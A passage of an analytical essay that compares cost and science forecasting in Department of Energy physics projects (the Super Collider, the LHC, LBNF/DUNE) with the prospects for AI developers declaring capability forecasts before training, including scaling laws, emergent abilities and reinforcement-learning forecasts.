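Rebaselining can also make a troubled project look healthy. Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source Upgrade had an original budget of $590 million, which GAO still listed as of January 2026. By May the budget was $979 million, 66 percent more, and the Department of Energy's *Project Dashboard* (2026) rated the project green. The same dashboard rated a fusion materials experiment at Oak Ridge red, although its budget was still the original $201 million.

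The colours measure progress against the current baseline. Officials use them as warnings of what may go wrong next, not as judgments of the original forecast. To count as a success at completion, the Berkeley project would normally have to cost no more than $649 million, 110 percent of its first baseline. AI developers also revise their plans, so if they were scored only against their latest declaration, they could replace their worst predictions before being scored.

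### Does a good record earn less oversight?

The order lets a program office with a good record take over much of its own oversight. To qualify, the office must have more than five active projects past CD-2 and an adequate project management office of its own. Ninety percent of the projects it completed over three years must have delivered their original scope without exceeding the original cost or schedule by more than 10 percent. The office needs the deputy secretary's approval for this exemption, and the deputy secretary must withdraw it if the office stops qualifying.

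An exempt office must still set baselines and meet them, report on its projects every month, and submit its approval documents. Independent cost estimates also continue. The exemption lets the office make critical decisions that would otherwise go to more senior officials, and its own staff do work that the department's Office of Project Management would normally do.

The Office of Science, which funds the department's particle physics, obtained this exemption in January 2011. Its application, *Request Approval for Office of Science Exemption from DOE Order 413.3B* (2010), cites a test that covered scope and cost but not schedule. In *Office of Science is Exempt from DOE Order 413.3B* (2011), the office's director told staff that losing the "hard won exemption" would harm the office's reputation and burden future projects. The accompanying table of requirements marked technology readiness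 assessments as not applicable, so the prototype standard described above has not applied to the office's projects in the same way.

It is unclear whether the office still holds the exemption. GAO described the office as generally exempt in July 2026, but the new order replaced the old one three weeks later. Under the 2011 memo, the arrangement was to stay in force until someone rescinded it. The new order lists standing arrangements for the Navy's reactor program and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, but does not mention one for the Office of Science.

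The office might not have qualified under the new test in fiscal 2026. All six of its projects in the department's three-year count met the cost and scope test, but LCLS-II's delay would leave it with at most five successes out of six, or 83 percent. LCLS-II finished in fiscal 2024, so it drops out of the count in fiscal 2027. The office's score could then recover without any change in how it manages projects. With so few projects, one result can decide whether an office qualifies. An AI developer that trains only a few frontier models a year would have the same problem if regulators judged it by whole runs, though each run could supply many separate predictions.

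The Department of Energy as a whole expected 17 of 24 projects, or 71 percent, to meet the cost and scope test in the three years to fiscal 2026, short of its 90 percent target. In the detector example above, a team that judged its risks correctly would finish within 10 percent of its baseline at least 92 percent of the time. The gap suggests that many of the department's baselines were too optimistic, although some projects failed because they did not deliver their scope. The count of successes may also be too high. One project counted as a success, a shaft at a nuclear waste site in New Mexico, cost 43 percent more than its baseline. The department may have excused the overrun because of an outside change, but the report gives no reason.

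The department has also begun to move approval closer to the people who build the projects. In March 2025 the energy secretary called for more delegation of projects up to $300 million. The Office of Science responded by letting laboratory directors, who work for the contractors that run the laboratories, approve critical decisions for 20 projects at nine laboratories. Officials said that they were already reviewing the same documents, so the change would save time and money. GAO warned that the change could weaken federal oversight, and noted that frequent independent reviews had helped the Office of Science succeed.

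NNSA's lawyers concluded that the agency could not delegate the same role to contractors, because it involves decisions that only the government may make. The new order nevertheless allows such delegation for projects below $300 million, and for some larger ones with low risk and a good record. Laboratory directors now decide whether 20 projects may proceed, including the red-rated fusion experiment at Oak Ridge.

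## How accurate have physics forecasts been, and what happens after a miss?

Officials check a physics project's cost and completion date against its plan. They rarely check whether the science turned out as physicists expected, even though projects win funding for the science they promise. Cost forecasts for the largest machines have often been badly wrong. The scientific forecasts include one of the best-founded predictions in modern physics and a widely shared expectation that failed.

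### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest accelerator, a 54-mile ring of magnets south of Dallas. The Department of Energy told Congress in 1987 that it would cost $5.3 billion. By January 1991 the estimate had risen to $8.25 billion, and the department repeatedly assured Congress that it would not rise again.

In *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), GAO told Congress that the main contractor still had no fully working system for tracking costs, although its contract required one. The contractor's accounts showed net savings of $2.1 million, but when auditors added the cost increases the contractor already knew about, they got a deficit of $19.9 million. The construction subcontractor was 19 percent behind schedule and 51 percent over budget. If that trend continued, its work would cost about $630 million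 more than the planned $1.25 billion. The Department of Energy replied that trends from such an early stage were unreliable.

Four months later, GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) explained where much of the increase came from. The $8.25 billion estimate left out $1.2 billion that the department hoped others would pay. Limits on annual funding would stretch out construction and add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. The department had also counted on $1.7 billion from foreign governments and now expected only about $400 million.

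Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after more than $2 billion had been spent on it. AIP's *Why the SSC Was Terminated* (1993) lists several causes besides the price, including pressure to cut the deficit and officials' embarrassing attempts to explain their bookkeeping. Few opponents attacked the science. In 1989, a senior official had said that the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. The department broke that threshold promise when it continued the project at $8.25 billion.

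### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's governing Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1996 at a cost of 2.6 billion Swiss francs and cut the laboratory's budget at the same time. The plan had no contingency. In September 2001 CERN's managers revealed that costs had grown by 850 million francs, or 33 percent.

Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) breaks down most of the increase. Magnet assembly cost 180 million francs more than expected, unplanned magnet prototypes added 150 million, outside contractors 150 million, a computing grid 120 million, and digging a cavern for one of the detectors 70 million. CERN's director general, Luciano Maiani, argued that only 480 million francs of the increase was for items in the original LHC budget, which made the overrun about 18 percent. CERN had expected its general budget to absorb the rest. The overrun was therefore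 18 or 33 percent, depending on which costs the forecast was meant to cover.

CERN could not easily get more money from its member states, so it covered much of the overrun by cutting other physics work, running its older accelerators less and reducing research on future ones. Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002) put the planned savings at about 500 million francs over eight years. CERN also postponed the start-up from 2005 to 2007 and the final payments from 2008 to 2010. A €300 million loan from the European Investment Bank helped finance the last phase of construction, though Agence Europe's *EUR 300 million loan for CERN* (2002) notes that the Council had foreseen such a loan in 1996.

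An outside committee blamed the laboratory's managers and made some 20 recommendations, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). CERN had been leaving staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which made in-house work look cheaper than it was. It began to include them and to compare spending regularly with progress. The Council was also partly responsible for the miss, because it had approved an ambitious machine with less money and no reserve. The 1996 figure was therefore partly negotiated and was not anyone's best estimate of the cost.

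The Large Hadron Collider was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electron volts (TeV). Its first beam circulated in September 2008, but a magnet fault soon stopped the machine for over a year. It began its main research program in 2010 at half its design energy and later reached 13.6 TeV.

### LBNF/DUNE

LBNF/DUNE will send a beam of neutrinos 800 miles through the earth from Fermilab, near Chicago, to detectors in a former gold mine in South Dakota. When the Department of Energy approved the basic design in 2015, it expected to pay $1.26 billion to $1.86 billion. By February 2020 its estimate was $2.6 billion, 40 percent higher than a year before. *Flagship Neutrino Project Working to Keep Costs Within Cap* (Thomas 2020) attributes the rise to more expensive excavation and to foreign partners who had promised less than the department hoped.

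The estimate was then close to $2.79 billion, the point at which the department's rules would have reopened the 2015 approval. Thomas reports that one way to stay below that figure was to lower the project's criteria for success, so that the team promised fewer and less capable detectors and could add the others later.

The department later split the experiment into two phases, and Scientific American reported that its full-scale start had slipped from this decade to the mid-2030s at the earliest. The department also divided the construction work into five subprojects, each with its own baseline. Mossey (2022) explains in *LBNF/DUNE-US Project Update* that it did this because excavation was ready for a baseline while the detector at Fermilab was still being developed. In February 2023 the department approved a new cost range of $3.16 billion to $3.68 billion, with a working estimate of $3.277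 billion.

That estimate is already out of date. Rameika (2026), in *HEP to DPF*, a presentation from the Department of Energy's high energy physics office, reports that buildings and other conventional construction at Fermilab came in at twice the planned cost, and that the project "can not meet scope" for $3.277 billion. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still uses the old figure, which it calls preliminary. Work continues, and Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (November 2026) describes crews assembling the steel frames that will hold the detectors.

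The LBNF/DUNE project as a whole has never had a baseline, although people often say that the department rebaselined it. The department plans to approve the last parts of that baseline in late fiscal 2027, more than 17 years after it accepted the need for the experiment. Cost growth before a baseline does not normally count as a miss, so the official scorecard may never show that the project's cost roughly doubled after 2015.

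Other physicists still bear the cost. The department has paused its plans for a new dark matter detector and will not consider DUNE's second phase until the first is nearly complete. Rameika expects existing projects and their start-up to use all the available money for five years. The particle physics budget fell by 2 percent in fiscal 2026, but the money left for research, after paying for projects and operations, fell by 8 percent.

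### How typical are these cases?

These three projects are famous partly because they went wrong. GAO judged the department's science projects more favorably overall in *Office of Science Has Kept Majority of Projects within Budget* (2008).

Results for the whole department are worse and have declined. The Department of Energy's *Contract/Project Management Performance Metrics* (2020) shows that 89 percent of construction projects in fiscal 2017 to 2019 passed the department's cost and scope test. The department's *Contract/Project Management Performance Metrics* (2026) forecast 73 percent for 2024 to 2026, and the figure had slipped to 71 percent by July. In the department's latest count, only 6 of the 12 projects that took more than five years to build met the schedule test, while all 11 shorter projects did. A training run takes months, so its forecasters would at least avoid the problems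 of forecasting ten years ahead.

Most of the department's big overruns are in nuclear weapons work. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) covers 28 projects with a combined cost of more than $30 billion. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that total overruns there grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and total delays from 9 years to 30. For NASA's 18 projects in development, GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports total overruns of nearly $4.7 billion and total delays of 14 years, though most of those projects had no new overrun or delay in the past year. GAO also found that four of seven major projects at the National Science Foundation had slipped by 4 to 27 months in about a year, and that the agency had reduced the scope of two.

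A project can keep to its total budget even if it forecast parts of that budget badly. PIP-II, the new Fermilab accelerator that will drive DUNE's beam, still has its original $978 million baseline. But the budget tables in the Department of Energy's request show that the expected cost of its equipment, the largest item, has risen 30 percent, from $379 million to $494 million, while its contingency has shrunk from $238 million to $71 million. Contingency exists to absorb such errors, so the project has kept its commitment, but anyone who looked only at the total would miss the error. An AI developer's declaration could have the same flaw if it predicted only a single overall score, because a model might match that score while being much better than expected at something dangerous.

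Costs can also move to another account. The department is paying for upgrades to two of the LHC's detectors, and each upgrade has a $200 million baseline. According to Rameika, each needs about $25 million more, which will come from the operations budget. If that money counted, both upgrades would end up at about 112 or 113 percent of their baselines, just over the cost test's 110 percent limit. Part of the money pays for goals beyond the required minimum, so the department has some grounds for leaving it out.

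### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, offers two explanations for estimates that are too low. One is optimism bias, a sincere error in which planners think through their own project step by step and give too little weight to everything that could go wrong. The other is strategic misstatement, in which planners deliberately give a low figure because an accurate one might lose them the project.

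In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published a study of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun across the whole sample was 28 percent, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would err in both directions and learn from experience, so much of the underestimation had to be deliberate.

That conclusion is premature, because selection alone can produce the same pattern, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013. Suppose ten proposed detectors would each really cost $500 million, and ten teams submit honest estimates scattered between $400 million and $600 million. A panel that funds the three lowest estimates will probably pick three that are too low, and all three projects will then overrun. P5 chooses among proposals in roughly this way, although it also considers how reliable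 each estimate looks.

The physics cases don't settle which explanation is right. The Super Collider's managers left out costs they knew about, which looks strategic, but they also seem to have believed that foreign money would arrive. The incentives for AI developers are more complicated, because a company may want investors to expect a very capable model and regulators to expect a harmless one. The direction of any misstatement would therefore depend on who reads the declaration.

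### Correcting an estimate with past projects

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which works whether the error is honest or not. It builds on advice from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to look at how similar efforts turned out before studying the details of one's own. A forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate to match. British transport officials adopted the method in 2004. Their guidance was to add 57 percent to the planners' figure for a rail project to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget.

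LEGEND-1000, a proposed experiment to look for a rare form of nuclear decay, can serve as an example. Its estimated cost is $500 million. Six physics projects give this reference class:

| Project | Earlier estimate | Later figure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced Photon Source Upgrade | $815 million (baseline) | $815 million | 1.00 |
| LCLS-II | $1.045 billion (baseline) | $1.133 billion | 1.08 |
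| Large Hadron Collider | 2.6 billion francs (1996) | 3.45 billion francs (2001) | 1.33 |
| Advanced Light Source Upgrade | $590 million (baseline) | $979 million | 1.66 |
| Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987) | $11 billion (1993) | 2.08 |
| LBNF/DUNE | $1.56 billion (middle of 2015 range) | $3.277 billion (2023) | 2.10 |

The median of the six ratios is about 1.49, which would raise LEGEND-1000's estimate to roughly $750 million. A more cautious funder could use the second-highest ratio, 2.08, and set aside $1.04 billion.

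The corrected estimate depends heavily on which projects go into the class. With only the three that had a formal baseline, the median is 1.08 and the corrected estimate is $540 million. With only the three earlier estimates, it is $1.04 billion. LEGEND-1000 is at an early stage, so the second group is the better match, but its three projects were chosen because they are well known for overruns. A real application would need dozens of cases, including unremarkable ones. The National Academies' *Measuring Performance and Benchmarking Project Management at the Department of Energy* (2005) found that the department collected performance data but had no system for comparing results with plans across projects.

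AI developers could build a reference class faster, because they train models much more often than physicists build colliders. If a developer's last 20 forecasts of some skill were too low by similar amounts, a reviewer could raise the next one to match without seeing the company's methods. The adjustment would fail if the new model used a very different training method.

### Why the LHC was bound to find something

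Physicists had an unusually strong argument that the LHC would make a discovery. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Hank Thacker studied the theory of very high-energy collisions between W bosons, which are among the particles that carry the weak force, the cause of some kinds of radioactivity. They found that without a Higgs boson or something else with the same effect, the theory predicts an interaction that strengthens with energy until the probabilities add up to more than one, which is impossible.

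A simplified version of the calculation shows where that happens. For head-on collisions in the most restrictive case, the strength of the interaction is approximately

a = E² / (16πv²),

where E is the collision energy and v is 246 billion electron volts (GeV), a constant known from radioactive decay. Probabilities stay within bounds only if a is no more than ½. That requires E² ≤ 8πv², so E can be at most about 5.0 × 246 GeV, or 1.2 TeV.

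Experiments that could explore energies around 1 TeV would therefore find either a Higgs boson, which would cancel the growth if its mass was below about 1 TeV, or W bosons interacting in some new, detectable way. Physicists called this a no-lose theorem. The LHC was designed to collide protons at 14 TeV, well above this range, because each collision takes place between smaller particles inside the protons that have only a fraction of that energy.

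On 4 July 2012 the two largest LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. Later measurements have closely matched the Higgs boson. The prediction of a Higgs boson was correct but very broad, since a mass of 300 or 700 GeV would also have satisfied it. Before the discovery, precision measurements of other particles had narrowed the likely mass to below roughly 160 GeV. A more specific hint turned out to be wrong. CERN (2001) reported signs of a Higgs at 115.6 GeV in data from its previous collider, but warned that they might be a statistical fluctuation.

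The guarantee came from a theory that had passed decades of tests and would have contradicted itself if nothing new had turned up. AI developers have no comparable theory. A larger model could fail to gain some skill, or gain one that nobody expected, without contradicting anything known about neural networks.

### Supersymmetry

Many theorists expected the LHC to find much more than the Higgs boson. Supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, would explain why the Higgs is so light. According to quantum theory, other particles should push the Higgs mass up to enormous values unless their effects cancel almost perfectly. The partner particles would cancel these effects automatically if they were not much heavier than the Higgs.

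This argument, known as naturalness, has no sharp limit like the one at 1.2 TeV. Heavier partners make the Higgs mass a greater coincidence, roughly in proportion to the square of their mass. If partners at 500 GeV implied a coincidence of one part in ten, partners at 2,000 GeV would imply one part in 160. That is less plausible but not impossible, and theorists never agreed on how much coincidence was too much.

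The LHC has found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. By the mid-2020s, its experiments had ruled out masses up to more than 2 TeV for the gluon's partner in the simplest versions of the theory. Supersymmetry could still be true, because it has over a hundred adjustable quantities and the partners could be heavier or harder to detect. But the expectation that they would be within the LHC's reach failed. Some physicists had turned that expectation into a prediction that could be scored. At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, they bet on whether supersymmetry would be found, and in 2016 the losers paid in cognac.

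### The dispute over failed predictions

Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist, made the best-known case against the field's forecasts in the book *Lost in Math* (2018) and in a *New York Times* essay the following January. Hossenfelder argues that naturalness was a preference for elegant theories and never a sound reason to expect new particles. When the particles did not appear, theorists moved their predictions to higher energies, and similar arguments then helped promote the next collider. Hossenfelder argues that the money for that collider would do more good elsewhere in physics.

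Collider physicists reply that the LHC was built to find out how the Higgs mechanism works, and that it succeeded. They regard supersymmetry as one of many possibilities the machine was meant to test, and ruling out possibilities is part of an experiment's job. The CERN theorist Michelangelo Mangano proposes judging a future collider by three criteria, none of which requires a prediction that new particles exist: the measurements it is guaranteed to deliver, how much new territory it can explore, and whether it can give clear yes-or-no answers to important questions.

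Hossenfelder is right that many theorists were too confident, and that they did not systematically lose funding or standing for it. But the failure to find supersymmetry weakens the case for a successor to the LHC more than the case for the LHC itself, which the no-lose argument justified without supersymmetry. Now that the Higgs has been found, no similar argument guarantees that the next machine will discover a new particle. Supporters of FCC-ee, the Higgs factory that CERN prefers, rely mainly on how precisely it would measure the Higgs, which a later panel could check.

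Forecasts of precision seem to have held up better than forecasts of discovery, although few people have systematically compared either with results. For example, planning studies from around 1999 expected ATLAS and CMS together to measure the W boson's mass to within about 15 million electron volts (MeV), using data from early running. ATLAS reached 19 MeV in 2017, and CMS alone beat the forecast in 2024, reaching 9.9 MeV. The measurements took far longer than planned because the sources of error were harder to control than expected.

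### Does anyone score the scientific forecasts?

No particle physics panel appears to have formally scored its predecessor's scientific forecasts. The 2023 P5 panel set up a subcommittee to avoid repeating its predecessor's cost errors, and Murayama and Heeger write that it also heard from leaders of the previous panel. But the 2023 panel published no account of which scientific expectations from 2014 had come true.

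The nearest thing to one is a slide, labelled "Not in the Report", that Touramanis (2024), a member of the panel, showed to British physicists. It compares how quickly DUNE was expected to gather data under the 2014 and 2023 plans. The measure is beam power multiplied by detector mass and time, so a 1.2-megawatt beam aimed at 20 kilotonnes of detector for five years would give 120 units. The slide shows how far the forecast moved in nine years, but both curves are predictions, because DUNE has not yet recorded any neutrinos from its beam.

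Physicists have some good reasons for not tracking how accurate their forecasts were. Results can take 20 years to arrive, after the panel has disbanded, and a field that punished wrong guesses about nature might stop proposing risky experiments. Neither reason applies well to AI. Testers can measure a new model within weeks, while the people who made the forecast are still in their jobs. A regulator would also be asking about the developer's own product, and the developer has a duty to know what it can do, whereas nobody has a duty to know the mass of an undiscovered particle.

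## Which capabilities can be predicted before training?

AI developers can predict a model's training loss fairly well before they train it. They are much worse at predicting which tasks the model will be able to do, and a pre-run declaration would mostly be about tasks.

### Predicting the loss

To forecast the loss of a large model, developers train a series of small ones, fit a scaling law to the results and extend it to the planned size. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that this equation described the final losses well:

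L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
- E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
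- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

Hoffmann's team modelled loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The computing power a run needs grows roughly in proportion to N × D. With ten times the computing power, a developer could multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.16, and the predicted loss would be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

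Loss forecasts look more impressive than they are, because ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 4 percent. In this example, a forecast that misses by 0.02 is within about one percent of the actual loss, but lowering the loss by that much would take 1.75 times the computing power.

In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula. Their revised constants give about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for the larger run. They also found that the original error ranges were far too narrow.

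Matching past results is also easier than predicting new ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to all of the reconstructed data, and it matched even the largest runs. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs, it was noticeably worse at predicting runs with up to 50 times the computing power. Their own formula, which also accounts for how much data the model processes between adjustments, did better at up to 1,000 times the computing power. But their largest run used about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ that regulators have discussed as a threshold.

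A scaling law holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to. If a developer changes the data or the design of the network, the constants in the law change. Tests on small models may have let OpenAI's staff foresee that their models' loss would fall faster in 2026, but an outsider with only the old curve could not have foreseen it.

### Why the loss does not show what a model can do

The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so a large change in one skill can barely affect it. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard chemistry question. An older model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent, and a new one gives it 90 percent. This improvement lowers the average loss by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That is less than one percent of the drop that ten times the computing power would bring.

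Long tasks are another problem for prediction, because steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden new ability when only finished tasks are counted. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it will finish 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it will finish 90 percent.

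Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how testers score the task, as in the 100-step example. Testers who recorded success at each step would have foreseen the improvement. This is a good argument for finer measurements, but the jump still matters, because someone breaking into a computer network needs the whole attack to work. Some abilities remain hard to foresee under any scoring method researchers have tried.

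### What OpenAI and Meta predicted

OpenAI published the best-known forecasts of a large model in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was very close.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most of the groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The omission matters because a new ability would show up on the hardest problems, and if small models almost never solve a problem, there is no trend to extend.

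Larger models had been getting worse at a task called hindsight neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and the model must say whether the bet was a good decision. The larger models before GPT-4 did worse because they judged the decision by the outcome, but a bet with excellent odds can still lose. GPT-4 got the questions right, though anyone who had extended the trend from earlier models would have predicted that it would fail.

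OpenAI made its loss forecast shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results, and registered the coding forecasts before training finished. These forecasts were close to pre-run declarations, but OpenAI published them only afterward. The report said that OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same, but this has not become common practice.

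In 2024, Meta predicted Llama 3's test scores in two steps. Its researchers first predicted the probability the model would give to the correct answers, a probability that changes smoothly as computing power grows. They then used earlier models to convert that probability into a score. For ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, they extrapolated from runs of up to 10²² operations to one of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

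The two-step method avoids part of the problem with sudden jumps, because the probability of a correct answer can rise long before the model starts choosing it. But the second step needs models that already score above chance. Meta used its older Llama 2 models for this, but a developer whose new model will be the first to do a task has no such models.

### How many tasks follow a trend?

The developers chose which forecasts to publish, so their successes do not show how often such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed the results of an earlier study that had tested models on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell.

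On some of the other 28 tasks, larger models did worse. On others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a trend, or showed no trend. Small changes in the method could also change the results. In one comparison, models trained on one dataset seemed to learn a task faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on programming code instead of web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, followed an irregular trend in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's.

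The 39 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a frontier developer. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. The models also had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and some tasks may have looked trendless only because every model was too small to do them. But a forecaster who has only small models would have the same difficulty.

Newer work suggests that average scores are much easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of different sizes in different ways and plotted each model's average score on five language tests against its loss. All the models fell on a single curve. Small models score close to zero on harder tests of mathematics, coding and trivia, so for those tests the paper measured how well each model predicted the correct answer, and again found a single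 curve.

Results for single tasks vary more. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on one task can change considerably between saved versions from the same run, especially for small models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the loss of models trained on chemical data fell steadily with more parameters, data or computing power, but their performance on chemistry tasks did not consistently improve with it. These models are specialised and much smaller than frontier models, but chemistry is one of the subjects that worry regulators most.

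Forecasts can be more accurate if they do not assume that every task follows the same kind of curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But the network needs accuracy data from earlier in the run it is predicting, so it cannot produce a forecast before the run begins. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most other methods require either a family of models trained at several sizes or good benchmark scores from many models, and neither exists for a new model architecture.

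All of these studies concern pretraining, but post-training can change the scores a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes large differences among models pretrained with similar amounts of computing power. It therefore estimates the upper end of what models with a given pretraining budget reach after post-training, rather than the typical result. That would suit a safety reviewer, who needs to know how capable skilled developers could make a model.

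### Predicting reinforcement learning

Developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago, and they understand its trends less well than those of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

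R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)ᵏ)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, M is the ceiling, or the highest success rate the method can reach, C is the computing power used so far, H is the amount needed for half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent and k is 2, close to the value for the team's own method. The model reaches 40 percent when C equals H, 52 percent when C is twice H and about 58 percent when C is four times H.

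In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about two percentage points in the estimated ceiling. These are good results, but the team measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling also depended on easily overlooked details. With one method they tried, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

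*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether such forecasts also work on other kinds of tasks. The researchers trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a formula with no ceiling to the early results, then continued both runs to nearly twice the computing power. Predictions for mathematics held up, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Both formulas matched the early results almost perfectly, so nobody could tell from them which formula to trust. The mathematics model then kept improving, as the formula without a ceiling predicted, while the other model levelled off.

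Both studies predict the later part of a run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecasting on 682 real runs. Forecasters received the first 20 percent of each run, along with its settings and code, and were scored on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. The best language models scored 0.66 on loss curves but only 0.43 on reinforcement learning rewards. The best conventional curve-fitting methods scored 0.62 and 0.13. Examples from related runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39 percent, so a developer with good records has an advantage over an outside reviewer. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

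A reviewer who could stop a run partway through could use forecasts like these. A developer that must write its declaration before training starts would have to rely on smaller runs, and there is less evidence that reinforcement learning results carry over from small models to large ones.

### Forecasting one model or the whole field

Predicting how good the best AI models will be in a year is often easier than predicting how good one company's next model will be. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast how well AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, would perform across the whole field by January 2026.

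The method first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. On older benchmarks, its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a method based on computing power alone. Release date was the better guide, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger budgets.

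For SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, they predicted a score of 54 percent with a simple set-up and 87 percent with the best available elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out a model's full ability. The strongest result by January 2026 was 80.9 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the second forecast. The same model scored about 74 percent with a simple agent that the benchmark's maintainers use, about 20 points above the first forecast. That agent was not identical to the simple set-up in the forecast, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. By then developers were training their models to work as agents, and elaborate set-ups added less.

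The forecast for Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, was 66 percent with good elicitation. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent, but it had ten attempts at each challenge, so the comparison is unfair to the forecasters.

Elicitation can matter more than the forecasting method. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-Bench Verified with their simple set-up, while the best public set-up reached 62 percent with the same model. A developer could predict a model's ability very well and still miss its score by 29 points because the testers used different tools.

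The researchers were also very uncertain about some of their forecasts. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A reviewer could not base a decision about a particular run on a range that wide.

A new model can depart from a steady trend in capability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI was not significantly accelerating the company's research as a whole. According to Decrypt's coverage, an internal capability index had risen steadily, but Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

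Google also made a large jump in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on Artificial Analysis' own intelligence index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model, released more than seven months earlier, was Google's last outside its cheaper Flash line. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had 53 points, so Argon's score could easily have surprised a forecaster who extrapolated from Google's last model but would not have surprised one who predicted the best score in the field.

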